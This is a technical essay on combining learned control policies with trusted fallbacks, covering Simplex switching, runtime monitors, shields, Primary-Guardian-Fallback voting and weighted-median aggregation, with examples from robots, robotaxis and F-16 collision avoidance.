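# Safe fallbacks and outlier rejection for learned policies

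## Learned policies, fallbacks and two kinds of error

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The observation can be a camera image, a set of joint angles or the speed of a car. The output is an action, such as a steering angle or a target position for a robot's gripper. Control engineers call the policy a "controller" and the action a "control input", and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on keeping such systems safe, presents both sets of terms. A learned policy is a trained model, and it comes without a proof that its actions are safe. In behavioural cloning, which *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes as a standard method, the model learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions from recorded demonstrations of a task.

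The policy runs in a control loop in which sensors take a measurement, the policy computes an action, motors or brakes carry it out, and the sensors measure again. This loop often has to run faster than a large model can compute. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one pass through a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements) takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motors in a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. On many robots, the policy therefore outputs a chunk of actions covering the next half second to two seconds, and the robot works through it while the model computes the next chunk. If the model runs again before the old chunk ends, the two chunks overlap and contain different predictions for the same moment.

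### Why a good average is not enough

Behavioural cloning reduces average error, but a low average can hide rare, large errors. A policy that is off by 0.1 degrees in 99,999 steering decisions and by 60 degrees in one has an average error of 0.1006 degrees, which looks excellent. At 50 decisions a second, though, it makes a 60-degree error about every 33 minutes.

Small errors can also compound. A slightly wrong action takes the system into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that in some simple, harmless-looking tasks, the policy's error when it runs exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case result, so most robots may not behave this way, but a low training error cannot rule it out. Nesti, Salamini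 and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, add further causes of bad outputs: objects absent from the training data, small malicious changes to the input, and computing hardware optimized for average speed, which delivers some outputs late.

Finding rare failures through ordinary testing can take a very large number of trials. A policy that fails with probability ε per trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). After 1/ε trials, the probability of seeing no failures is still about 37 percent, and pushing it below 5 percent takes about 3/ε trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have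 to drive at least 100 million miles, or about 300 million for 95 percent confidence.

They also encountered this problem in practice. Their simulated humanoid, trained over 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester running tens of thousands of random trials would probably have seen no falls. But a search guided by the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent found a fall in a median of 33 episodes.

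Robotaxis show the same pattern on public roads. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Yet in November 2026, shortly after California banned the cars from its freeways, Waymo recalled its fleet's software over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan recounts in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which a police car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. I think these facts are compatible, because the crash figure is an average over ordinary miles, very few of which contain a rolling road block.

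### What makes a fallback trustworthy, and what it costs

A fallback is a simpler policy that engineers trust to keep the system safe, though it usually performs worse than the learned policy. A car's fallback may simply brake to a stop. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback might fly a safe circle.

A fallback can be trusted because it is simple enough to prove correct and test thoroughly. For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, a distance d away, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Under full braking it travels v²/(2a) before stopping, so braking prevents the crash exactly when v² ≤ 2ad. Hobbs and colleagues, who use this example, point out that a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Even with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop. A state from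 which the fallback can still keep the system safe is called a recoverable state. The inequality identifies every recoverable state in this example, but nobody can write a comparable formula for a typical large network steering from camera images.

The proof is about a model of the car, and on a wet road the true value of a is smaller than the one in the formula. Testing is therefore still needed, and it is more informative for a fallback than for a learned policy. A simple braking routine has few ways to go wrong, and it stays the same when somebody retrains the learned policy, so earlier test results still apply. Hobbs and colleagues even advise against a separate safety mechanism wherever a simple controller can do the whole job. The extra layer adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. It is worth adding when only a complex policy performs well enough and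 nobody can certify that policy.

A car that stops as a fallback fails to reach its destination, and the stop can itself be a hazard. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway in October 2025, though the vehicle was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it without trouble. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The same article reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Sudden stops can also injure people inside the car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a report of sprains and whiplash among people test-driving Waymo and Zoox vehicles, with sudden stops as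 the most common cause.

A cautious response that works for one car can also cause problems when a whole fleet makes it at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of requests delayed answers and added to congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, mentions videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about outages so that they hesitate less.

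### Four ways to combine proposals

Engineers run both the learned policy and the fallback because the first performs well and the second is safe. For example, NVIDIA says that its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for the core driving and a parallel classical system for safety. Such a design also needs a way to choose which action the car takes.

A proposal is a candidate action from the learned policy, one of several copies of it, or the fallback. An aggregation rule is a function that turns several proposals into the one action the system executes. These rules fall into four families.

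1. Choose one: the learned proposal, the fallback's action and the current state go in, and one of the two actions comes out, unchanged in the basic form that engineers call the Simplex architecture.
2. Take a middle value: several proposals go in, each with a weight if some deserve more say than others, and their median comes out.
3. Mix: a learned action and a trusted one go in, together with a trust parameter λ that sets how far the output may follow the learned policy, and an action between the two comes out.
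4. Combine probability distributions: each source supplies a probability for every possible action, and a single distribution comes out, from which the system picks its action.

The borders between the families are not sharp. Nesti and colleagues build a switch of the first kind and mention blending as another way to hand control back and forth. In practice, the families differ in how they treat an outlier, a proposal far from what the sound proposals suggest. A switch can discard it if the monitor (the component that decides whether the system may execute a proposal) detects that it is dangerous. A median can exclude it without a test for danger, as long as enough of the other proposals are sound. A mix with fixed proportions always includes some of it. When the proposals are probability distributions, the result depends on how they are combined and on how much probability each source assigns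 to the bad action.

### Independent and systematic errors

All of this assumes that there are sound proposals to outvote or replace the bad one. Whether there are depends on what made that proposal bad, and overlapping plans are a good test case.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that has to put a can into a bin. The policy makes a new plan every two time steps, and each plan extends far enough ahead that seven or eight plans cover any given moment. The usual way to merge them is temporal ensembling, a weighted average that *NestDex* (2026) also uses to smooth the transitions from one plan to the next. In Jiang's setup the weights are nearly equal, with the oldest of eight plans counting for 93 percent as much as the newest.

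Suppose seven plans place the gripper at 28, 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 and 32 centimetres along the table. Their average and median are both 30. Then the camera drops one frame, and the plan made from that blank image puts the gripper at 100 instead of 30. The average rises to 40, but the median stays at 30 because the other six plans are still close to 30.

In the next case, the camera is restored, but a sticker on the table has a pattern that happens to push the policy's output to the right. Every plan comes from an image with the sticker in it, so all seven shift by the same 10 centimetres, to 38, 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 and 42. The average is 40 again, but this time the median is also 40. The plans agree as closely as they did without the sticker, so a monitor that looks for disagreement would not detect the shift.

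Jiang's measurements roughly follow this pattern. When two of every seven camera images were blank, the arm's success rate fell from 100 percent to 51 percent with the average and to 69 percent with the median. The median recovered only part of the loss because a policy without an image often proposes a wrong action that falls within the range of the sound ones, so it does not stand out. With an adversarial patch fixed in the scene, success was 19 percent under both rules, and the choice of rule changed the outcome in three of 200 paired attempts. All of these results come from simulations, and the patch was drawn into the image rather than printed and filmed.

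The blank frame represents independent errors, where an error in one proposal doesn't change the chance of an error in the others. The sticker represents systematic errors, which engineers call common-mode errors. These have a common cause, so they affect several proposals at once and in the same direction. If each of seven plans is badly wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, then four or more are wrong together about once in 370 moments, which is enough to make the median wrong. If a common cause makes all seven wrong together 10 percent of the time, the median is also wrong 10 percent of the time, so seven plans are no safer than one.

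Real faults lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. A camera that has just dropped a frame may well drop the next one too, so even blank frames are not strictly independent. A median needs only that bad proposals stay in the minority. Independence is not strictly necessary for this, but it is the usual reason to expect it. Common causes of error are easy to find. Copies of one policy share their training data, and plans made seconds apart share a camera and a scene.

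Choosing among the four families therefore requires knowing which rules reject outliers, how many they can reject, and how much this protection reduces performance when nothing is wrong. It is harder to determine which rules, if any, still protect the system when its proposals are wrong at the same time.

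## Switching control to the fallback

The most direct way to use a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which lets the learned policy act while the fallback could still recover the system and switches control just before recovery becomes impossible. Its safety guarantee depends on knowing which states are recoverable, not on the quality of the learned policy. Identifying those states takes most of the work and resources.

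### One step of a Simplex system

Every control step runs in the same order:

1. The sensors measure the current state, for example a car's speed and its distance from a wall.
2. The learned policy proposes an action.
3. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that this action would produce one step later.
4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the system executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action.

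A simpler monitor that checks only whether the predicted state is itself an accident can intervene too late, because heavy things take time to stop. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The system makes ten decisions a second, and when the car is 41 metres from the wall, the learned policy proposes to hold the speed. The simple monitor approves, because one step later the car will be 39 metres from the wall and intact. But from 39 metres, even full braking ends in a collision at about 3 metres per second. The simple monitor would keep approving until the car was within 2 metres of the wall, where full braking could lower the impact speed only to about 19.5 metres per second at best.

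The Simplex monitor rejects the proposal at 41 metres because a car at 39 metres and 20 metres per second is not recoverable. The fallback then brakes, and the car stops with a metre to spare.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give a general definition of recoverable states in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s under action a, and let β(s) be the fallback's action in state s. The recoverable states are the largest set R that contains no accident states and that the fallback never leaves, so f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. A system that starts in R is safe because it always stays in R. If the monitor accepts a proposed action, it has already checked that the next state is in R. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts from a state in R, so the next state is also in R by definition.

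This proof does not depend on the learned policy. Its proposals could be random, or all wrong in the same direction, and the system would still be safe. This guarantee is much stronger than a median's, which fails once a majority of the proposals are bad. But the proof assumes a correct model, a correct measurement of the state and a working fallback, and an error in any one of them can invalidate it. For instance, if the same camera feeds the policy and the monitor, one fault can cause errors in both. A wrong model is just as serious. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that began braking 41 metres from the wall hits it at about 8.5 metres per second.

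The monitor has to intervene early when the fallback can do very little. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and no controller can take a dose back. The device's fallback is to switch off the pump, which is the most cautious action it can take. The monitor must therefore reject an excessive dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

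For the prediction in step 3, the monitor can simulate one step if the model is exact, or compute every state that might follow if wind or other disturbances make the outcome uncertain. It can also skip the prediction and shrink the region inward by the furthest distance the system can move in one step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery robot, reducing the allowed deviation by 5 centimetres because the robot cannot move further than that between two decisions. Nesti and colleagues used neither a prediction nor such a margin for a motor-driven pendulum that has to stay upright. Their computer had little time to spare, and their estimate of the recoverable region was already much smaller than the real one. Nothing went wrong in their experiments, though they acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction.

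The same kind of system has protected F-16 jets since autumn 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

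### Checking a plan instead of proving a fallback

Few systems have a formula for their recoverable states as simple as the car's. Hobbs and colleagues explain how to simulate the fallback from the predicted state at run time instead. The state is recoverable if the simulation reaches, without an accident, a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in a circle. This takes more computing during operation but avoids mapping all the recoverable states beforehand.

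*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the fallback be correct. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery.) The fallback is an unverified planner that takes the action the learned policy has just proposed and adds further actions intended to bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If every state is acceptable, and the system can repeat the last action forever without an accident, the monitor stores the sequence in place of the old one. The system then executes the first action of the stored sequence, whether new or old.

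The car example shows why this works. At 43 metres from the wall, the planner suggests holding the speed for one step and then braking. That plan would stop the car a metre short of the wall, so the monitor stores it and the car holds its speed. At 41 metres the planner suggests the same thing, but the plan would now end in a crash, so the monitor rejects it. The car instead follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake now. The monitor has already checked that this stops the car in time.

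So the system always has a tested plan in storage, provided that it had one at the start, even if the new plan is bad, late or missing. But a monitor that rejected every plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the learned policy keeps full control if all its actions are recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

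The study's main test simulates F-16s that start on a large circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. An autopilot steers each aircraft straight to the other side, which would cause a collision in the middle. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress an older collision-avoidance system designed for pairs of aircraft. The networks have no proof of safety, and the study uses them for larger groups.

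With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Adding the monitor and stored plans, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the monitored system kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The monitored system also intervened less. In a case with four aircraft where both versions were safe, the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and bent their paths far from the direct line, while the monitored system let them pass at 1,600 feet.

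A margin of half a foot is acceptable when the same simulation is used to check the plan and fly the aircraft, but wind can push real aircraft off the predicted path. For seven ground robots, Mehmood and colleagues included measurement errors and disturbances in the check, which took about 2 milliseconds. But they consider calculations that account for these effects intractable at present for large nonlinear systems, and the fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables.

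Computing time is the other limit. Mehmood and colleagues' program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and it has two seconds for each decision. If it simulates the aircraft one after another, it can cover about seven seconds of flight for all fifteen, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A slow program would still be safe, because the system continues with its stored plan, but it would take control away from the autopilot more often. Mehmood and colleagues describe their design as turning a proof problem into a problem of speed, which seems fair.

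### Shields

A shield applies the same test to single actions, either before or after the policy chooses. A shield that acts before the choice gives the policy a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the policy picks the one it rates highest. This suits problems with a few distinct options, such as staying in lane, changing lanes or braking. The policy's software must be able to accept such a list.

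The other type lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It needs no access to the policy's internals, so engineers can add it to almost any existing system. The replacement can be the fallback's action, as in Simplex, or the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe the second option as a family of filters that solve a small optimization problem at every step.

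The closest safe action is gentler at first than the Simplex fallback. In the example of the car at 41 metres, the fallback brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared, but about 2.5 would keep the next state recoverable. A filter that changes the proposal as little as possible would therefore brake at half strength. This would give the learned policy partial control for another tenth of a second but use up the whole metre of margin, after which only full braking would save the car. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much one trusts the figure for the brakes.

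### Handing control back

A monitor also needs a rule for ending an intervention. Phan and colleagues recount that in the original Simplex design, the learned policy stayed off until a person switched it on again. That is safe, but one false alarm could keep the learned policy off for the rest of the mission.

Returning control to the learned policy as soon as the state is comfortably recoverable again, with the same threshold in both directions, tends to cause oscillation. The fallback brakes for one step and creates a little room, the learned policy uses the room to accelerate, the monitor triggers, and the fallback brakes again. Every step is recoverable, but the car lurches several times a second. Jäger and colleagues and Nesti and colleagues warn that rapid switching can even make a system unstable when each controller is stable on its own.

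One remedy is to use two thresholds. Nesti and colleagues calculate an instability index that is 0 when their pendulum is upright and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback is certain to recover it. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Phan and colleagues also use two thresholds, for a small wheeled robot that avoids obstacles. When the robot is at top speed, the fallback takes over if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle is less than 41 centimetres, and the learned policy regains control at 81 centimetres. They also tried simulating the learned policy for several steps and returning control to it only if the monitor would not intervene during those steps.

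Jäger and colleagues instead use a minimum time, which control engineers call a dwell time. They simulated their fallback from thousands of starting positions and measured how long it took to bring the robot back to its path. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, so the fallback always keeps control for at least that long. This reliably prevents oscillation but reduces speed.

### Training a policy behind a filter

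Engineers can switch the filter on while the policy is still learning, so that its early mistakes do no damage. In theory, this need not make the final policy worse, even though the policy never explores dangerous situations.

The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the world responds. If the filter does not change during training, it can be treated as part of the environment, so a learning method that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment can find the best one here too. A filter that rejects only unrecoverable actions never alters a policy that proposes only recoverable ones. With enough training, the learner therefore does at least as well as the best such policy. This argument does not cover filters that also reject recoverable actions. Whether an action is recoverable also depends on the fallback. If the fallback can only brake, the filter will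 reject manoeuvres that a good driver could recover from by swerving.

The theory covers the policy and the filter together. An experiment by Phan and colleagues shows that the policy by itself can perform much worse. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two standard learning methods for a million time steps each. In one version, whenever the learner proposed an unrecoverable action, the fallback's action replaced it both on the pendulum and in the training data. In the other, the training data kept the learner's proposal with a large penalty, and the fallback ended the attempt safely.

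The researchers then ran each controller from 1,000 starting positions and stopped a run at the first unrecoverable proposal. The controllers trained with replaced actions made such a proposal in all 1,000 runs, after an average of about 15 steps. The penalized ones completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. This is probably because replacing a bad action gives the controller a good outcome, so nothing in training discourages it from proposing the same action again. The filter would still keep the pendulum safe with the controllers trained this way, but the fallback would be doing much of the balancing.

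The penalty also works after deployment. The fallback had to take over in 456 of the wheeled robot's 10,000 trips. While the fallback was in control, the learned policy kept proposing actions that the robot did not execute, and a training program used their simulated results to update the policy. Afterwards, Phan and colleagues tested the policy without its fallback from 1,000 starting points. The number of trips with an unrecoverable proposal had dropped from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to a new place.

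### Three components, none of them fully trusted

Simplex relies completely on its monitor and its fallback, and nobody can prove either of them correct for a self-driving car in traffic. Two-out-of-three voting, an older engineering method, doesn't rely completely on any one component. Three components perform the same task and the system uses the majority result, so it tolerates any single error.

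Voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a vehicle ahead, but not when the answer is a path. Three systems that trace the edge of a lane will each produce a slightly different curve, even if all three curves are good enough to drive on.

Mobileye, a maker of self-driving technology, gets around this with a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian only checks whether that path is acceptable, which turns the problem back into a yes-or-no question. The car follows the primary's path if it is acceptable and a path from the fallback otherwise.

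This design tolerates any single error, just as voting does. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its path and the car uses the fallback's good one. If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects the primary's good path and the car follows the fallback's, which is also good. If only the fallback is wrong, the car never uses its path. Any two errors together produce a bad path. For example, if the primary and the guardian are both wrong, the guardian approves the primary's bad path. If each component errs once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, the combination errs about three times in a million.

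Primary-Guardian-Fallback is wired almost the same way as Simplex, but it protects against different failures. Simplex is safe however many bad proposals it receives, but only if the monitor works. Primary-Guardian-Fallback stays safe when the monitor fails, as long as nothing else fails at the same time. Its error rate of three in a million also assumes that components fail independently. If a condition such as low sun makes two components fail together once in 10,000 decisions, the error rate is at least 100 in a million.

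### Monitors that learn what is safe

All the monitors so far need a model of the system. If no good model is available, the monitor can learn one from data, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) models the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is small near situations in the data and grows with distance from them. Before the learned policy acts, a shield predicts what would happen if the system took the proposed action once and then followed the fallback for a fixed number of steps. It permits the action only if the system would, with high probability, stay safe throughout and return to a small region where the fallback can hold it indefinitely.

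This method requires a fair amount of prior knowledge. Somebody must supply the fallback and the small region around its resting point. The system must respond smoothly to its inputs, the disturbances must have a known limit, and the sensor noise must follow a known distribution. The model must also be well calibrated, meaning its predicted uncertainty matches its real errors. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations on standard control tasks, and higher rewards than competing methods.

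The theorem adds up the risk from every step. To keep the total below 1 percent over 1,000 steps, the shield must limit the risk to 0.001 percent per step. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. Keeping the total below 1 percent for an hour would require limiting the risk per step to about one in 18 million. No realistic amount of data can confirm that a model's uncertainty is accurate at that level, so for long operation the guarantee depends mostly on the assumptions about smoothness and noise.

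Switching is harder for a robot that works from camera images, because its state is not a short list of positions and speeds. Some safety filters therefore use a trained network to compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state. Another network learns how the latent state changes with each action, and the filter learns which states lead to failure. The predictions are least reliable in scenes unlike the training data, where the network may confidently predict that the robot can recover when it can't. One solution is to classify unfamiliar latent states as failures too, so that the filter avoids them as it would a collision and hands over to the fallback before the robot reaches them.

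Switching to the fallback assumes that the system can recognize an unfamiliar scene. A common measure is how much several copies of the network disagree, but the copies can also agree on a wrong answer. A scene can also be unfamiliar without being dangerous, so a new tablecloth may stop a robot that could have done its job.

Developers can apply the same idea to agents built on language models, which act by sending messages, editing files or buying things. An ordinary guardrail is a program that screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. But stopping an agent partway through a task is not always safe. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the guardrail then blocks it from booking another, the customer has no flight. A guardrail with a fallback policy would learn to estimate whether the task can still end acceptably, and would take over with corrective actions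 while that is possible. In Simplex terms, the agent is in a recoverable state while an email is still a draft, but often not after sending it.

The assumptions are less well supported for language-model agents than for any physical system in this section. No equation predicts how a customer or a website will respond, so the guardrail learns which states are recoverable entirely from its training examples. The fallback is usually a language model too, and nobody can prove it correct the way they can a braking routine. A low failure rate in tests is useful evidence about the tested tasks, but the rate may be higher on others.

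### What frequent intervention costs

A fallback affects performance only while it is in control, so the loss depends on how often the monitor switches to it and for how long. Jäger and colleagues measured this loss for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its fallback is a simple steering rule limited to 0.5 metres per second. Each controller drove 30 times on each of two simulated tracks, one gently curved and one with sharp corners.

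| Controller | Curved track: average speed (m/s) | Curved track: largest deviation (m) | Sharp corners: average speed (m/s) | Sharp corners: largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.544 | 0.227 | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Fallback alone | 0.498 | 0.202 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Both, with switching | 0.543 | 0.192 | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Half-trained policy alone | 0.784 | 2.875 | 0.805 | 2.753 |
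| Half-trained policy, with switching | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.936 |

On the curved track, the learned policy stayed close to the path by itself, and the combined system was just as fast. On the track with corners, the learned policy by itself broke the 1-metre limit. The switch prevented this, but the combined system kept less than 1 percent of the learned policy's speed advantage over the fallback. The fallback's minimum time in control, 12.45 seconds, probably explains much of the loss. At half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight parts of the track are only 7.5 to 10 metres long. After an intervention at a corner, the fallback would therefore still be driving for most of the way to the next one.

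The last row of the table also raises a safety concern. Before these tests, Jäger and colleagues ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of the fallback and concluded that it would never let the robot stray more than 0.681 metres from the path. With the half-trained policy, the robot strayed 0.936 metres, which was within the permitted limit only because that limit was generous. The simulations had used random paths without corners as sharp as those in the tests.

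*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) presents a switch that needs no model of the system. Many training methods produce both a policy and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. At every step, the wrapper uses the critic's estimate and a random number to decide whether to execute the learned action or the fallback's. A setting determines how readily it chooses the learned action.

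The wrapper's guarantee also differs from that of Simplex. The wrapper assumes a fallback that provably reaches a goal, such as a pendulum standing upright, and stays there, and it inherits that property. It does not detect or prevent dangerous states on the way, so a pendulum could knock something over while swinging up and the guarantee would still hold. In four simulated tasks, the wrapper reached the goal at the highest possible rate.

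How much the fallback contributes to this success depends on the setting. Suppose a cautious setting makes the wrapper run the fallback for 90 percent of actions while it controls a pendulum. The learned policy could still provide more than 10 percent of the benefit, because swinging the pendulum up takes a short time and holding it up takes the rest. A policy that contributes only to the swing could save effort in the part of the task where it matters. But we can learn little about the learned policy from a high success rate at such a setting. An engineer who sees these proportions should ask whether the fallback alone would be enough. If it would, Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving out the extra layer.

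Improving the learned policy reduces the performance lost to safety only up to a point, because even a perfect policy must stay within the states from which the fallback can recover. Beyond that point, the fallback has to improve. Jäger and colleagues suggest giving the monitor several fallbacks to choose from, each suited to a different situation. A robot with one steering rule for corners and another for straight stretches could recover from more states, so its monitor would need to intervene less often.

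## The weighted median and the weight of the fallback

A weighted median needs no monitor, unlike a Simplex switch, but it needs several proposed actions for the same moment, and sound proposals must hold most of the weight. The rule is easiest to analyse when an action is a single number, such as a speed or a steering angle.

If we sort the proposals from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order, the weighted median is the value at which the running total first reaches half of the total weight.

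Suppose a warehouse cart sets its forward speed to the weighted median of six proposals. The fallback is to stand still, a speed of 0, and has a weight of 0.4. Five copies of a learned policy, each with a weight of 0.12, propose 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0 metres per second. Adding up the weights from the slowest proposal gives 0.4 after the fallback and 0.52 after the proposal of 1.0. That is more than half the total weight, so the cart drives at 1.0 metres per second. The weighted mean is 1.63 metres per second, which is faster than any of the four sensible copies proposed.

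The two rules differ because the weighted median minimizes the weighted sum of distances to the proposals, as defined in *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026), while the mean minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances. With plain distances, each proposal pulls on the output with a force equal to its weight, however far away it is. At a speed of 0, the five copies pull upwards with 0.6 against the fallback's 0.4, so the output moves up. At 1.0, the upward pull is only 0.48 against 0.52, so the output stops there. With squared distances, the pull also grows with distance, so the proposal of 9.0 has far more influence than its weight alone would give it.

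### Why extreme values cannot drag the median away

The weighted median stays in the clean range, the interval between the smallest and largest uncorrupted proposals, as long as corrupted proposals hold less than half the weight. This is true whatever values the corrupted proposals take, even if an attacker who knows the rule picks them. The clean range includes the fallback's action if the fallback works.

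Let L and U be the smallest and the largest uncorrupted proposals. The proposals below L are all corrupted and together hold less than half the weight, so the running total cannot reach half before L. The uncorrupted proposals all lie at or below U and together hold more than half the weight, so the total must reach half by U. The median therefore lies between L and U, however large or small the corrupted values are.

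If a fault changes four of the cart's five learned proposals to 100 and leaves only the one at 1.0 unchanged, the corrupted proposals have a total weight of 0.48. The running total of the weights reaches 0.52 at 1.0, so the cart still drives at 1.0 metres per second, while the weighted mean rises to 48.1.

One corrupted proposal can move the mean as far as an attacker likes. To raise the cart's mean speed to 100, one copy has to propose about 829. A real motor has a top speed, so in practice the attacker can push the machine only to its physical limit, but that may still do harm.

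Statisticians summarize this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs an attacker must corrupt to move the output arbitrarily far. For a mean of M inputs the share is 1/M, which approaches 0 as M grows. For a median with equal weights it is about one half. For a weighted median, the threshold is half of the weight rather than half of the inputs. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) proves this for a more general kind of median, whose inputs are probability distributions. Any group of inputs with at least half the weight can move that median arbitrarily far. An attacker who can corrupt only learned proposals would need all five of the cart's copies. But if the fallback fails, one bad copy is enough, because the fallback and that copy together hold 0.52 of the weight.

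Jiang checked the guarantee on simulated robot arms, taking a separate median for each component of the action. In 53,704 time steps, some but fewer than half of the overlapping plans were corrupted. The median stayed within the clean range in all of these steps, while the mean left it in 81 to 93 percent of them, depending on the task and the amount of corruption.

An action within the clean range can still be bad. Suppose four sound copies of a policy steer around a tree, two of them 10 degrees to the left and two 10 degrees to the right, and a corrupted fifth copy proposes going straight. The median action is to go straight, which is within the clean range but hits the tree. This problem is less common with speeds, since a speed between two safe speeds is usually safe.

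The guarantee also weakens gradually before it fails. *Weight for Robustness* (2025), a paper on training a model across many computers when some are faulty, bounds the median's squared error by the spread of the sound inputs times (1 + p/(1 − 2p))², where p is the corrupted share of the weight. This factor is 1.3 when one proposal of weight 0.12 is corrupted and 169 when four are. But this is an upper bound, and the cart's speed did not change at all in the same situation. The bound grows because corrupted proposals near the halfway mark can push the output to the edge of the clean range, which may be far from most of the sound proposals.

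### What the fallback's weight does

Let w be the fallback's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The output can rise above the fallback's action only if the running total of weights is still below half after counting the fallback, so the proposals above it must hold more than half of the total weight. The same is true for proposals below it, apart from ties. The learned proposals hold 1 − w of the weight, so a share of 0.5/(1 − w) of the learned weight must lie on one side to move the output away from the fallback's action.

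If the fallback's weight w is more than 1/2, the learned proposals can never hold a majority, so the output is always the fallback's action. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) gives an example of the same effect with other kinds of data. One input outweighs all the others combined, so it alone determines the median, and anyone who corrupts it controls the result.

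For the cart, w is 0.4 and the required share is 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent. Four copies out of five are only 80 percent, so all five must propose to drive forward before the cart moves. Because copies come in whole numbers, many different weights produce exactly the same behaviour. With five equal copies, there are only four cases:

| Fallback's weight | Copies that must lie on one side of the fallback | Cart's speed in the example (m/s) | Corrupted copies the rule tolerates | Copies that are enough to stop or reverse the cart |
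|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Between 1/6 and 3/8 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Between 3/8 and 1/2 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |
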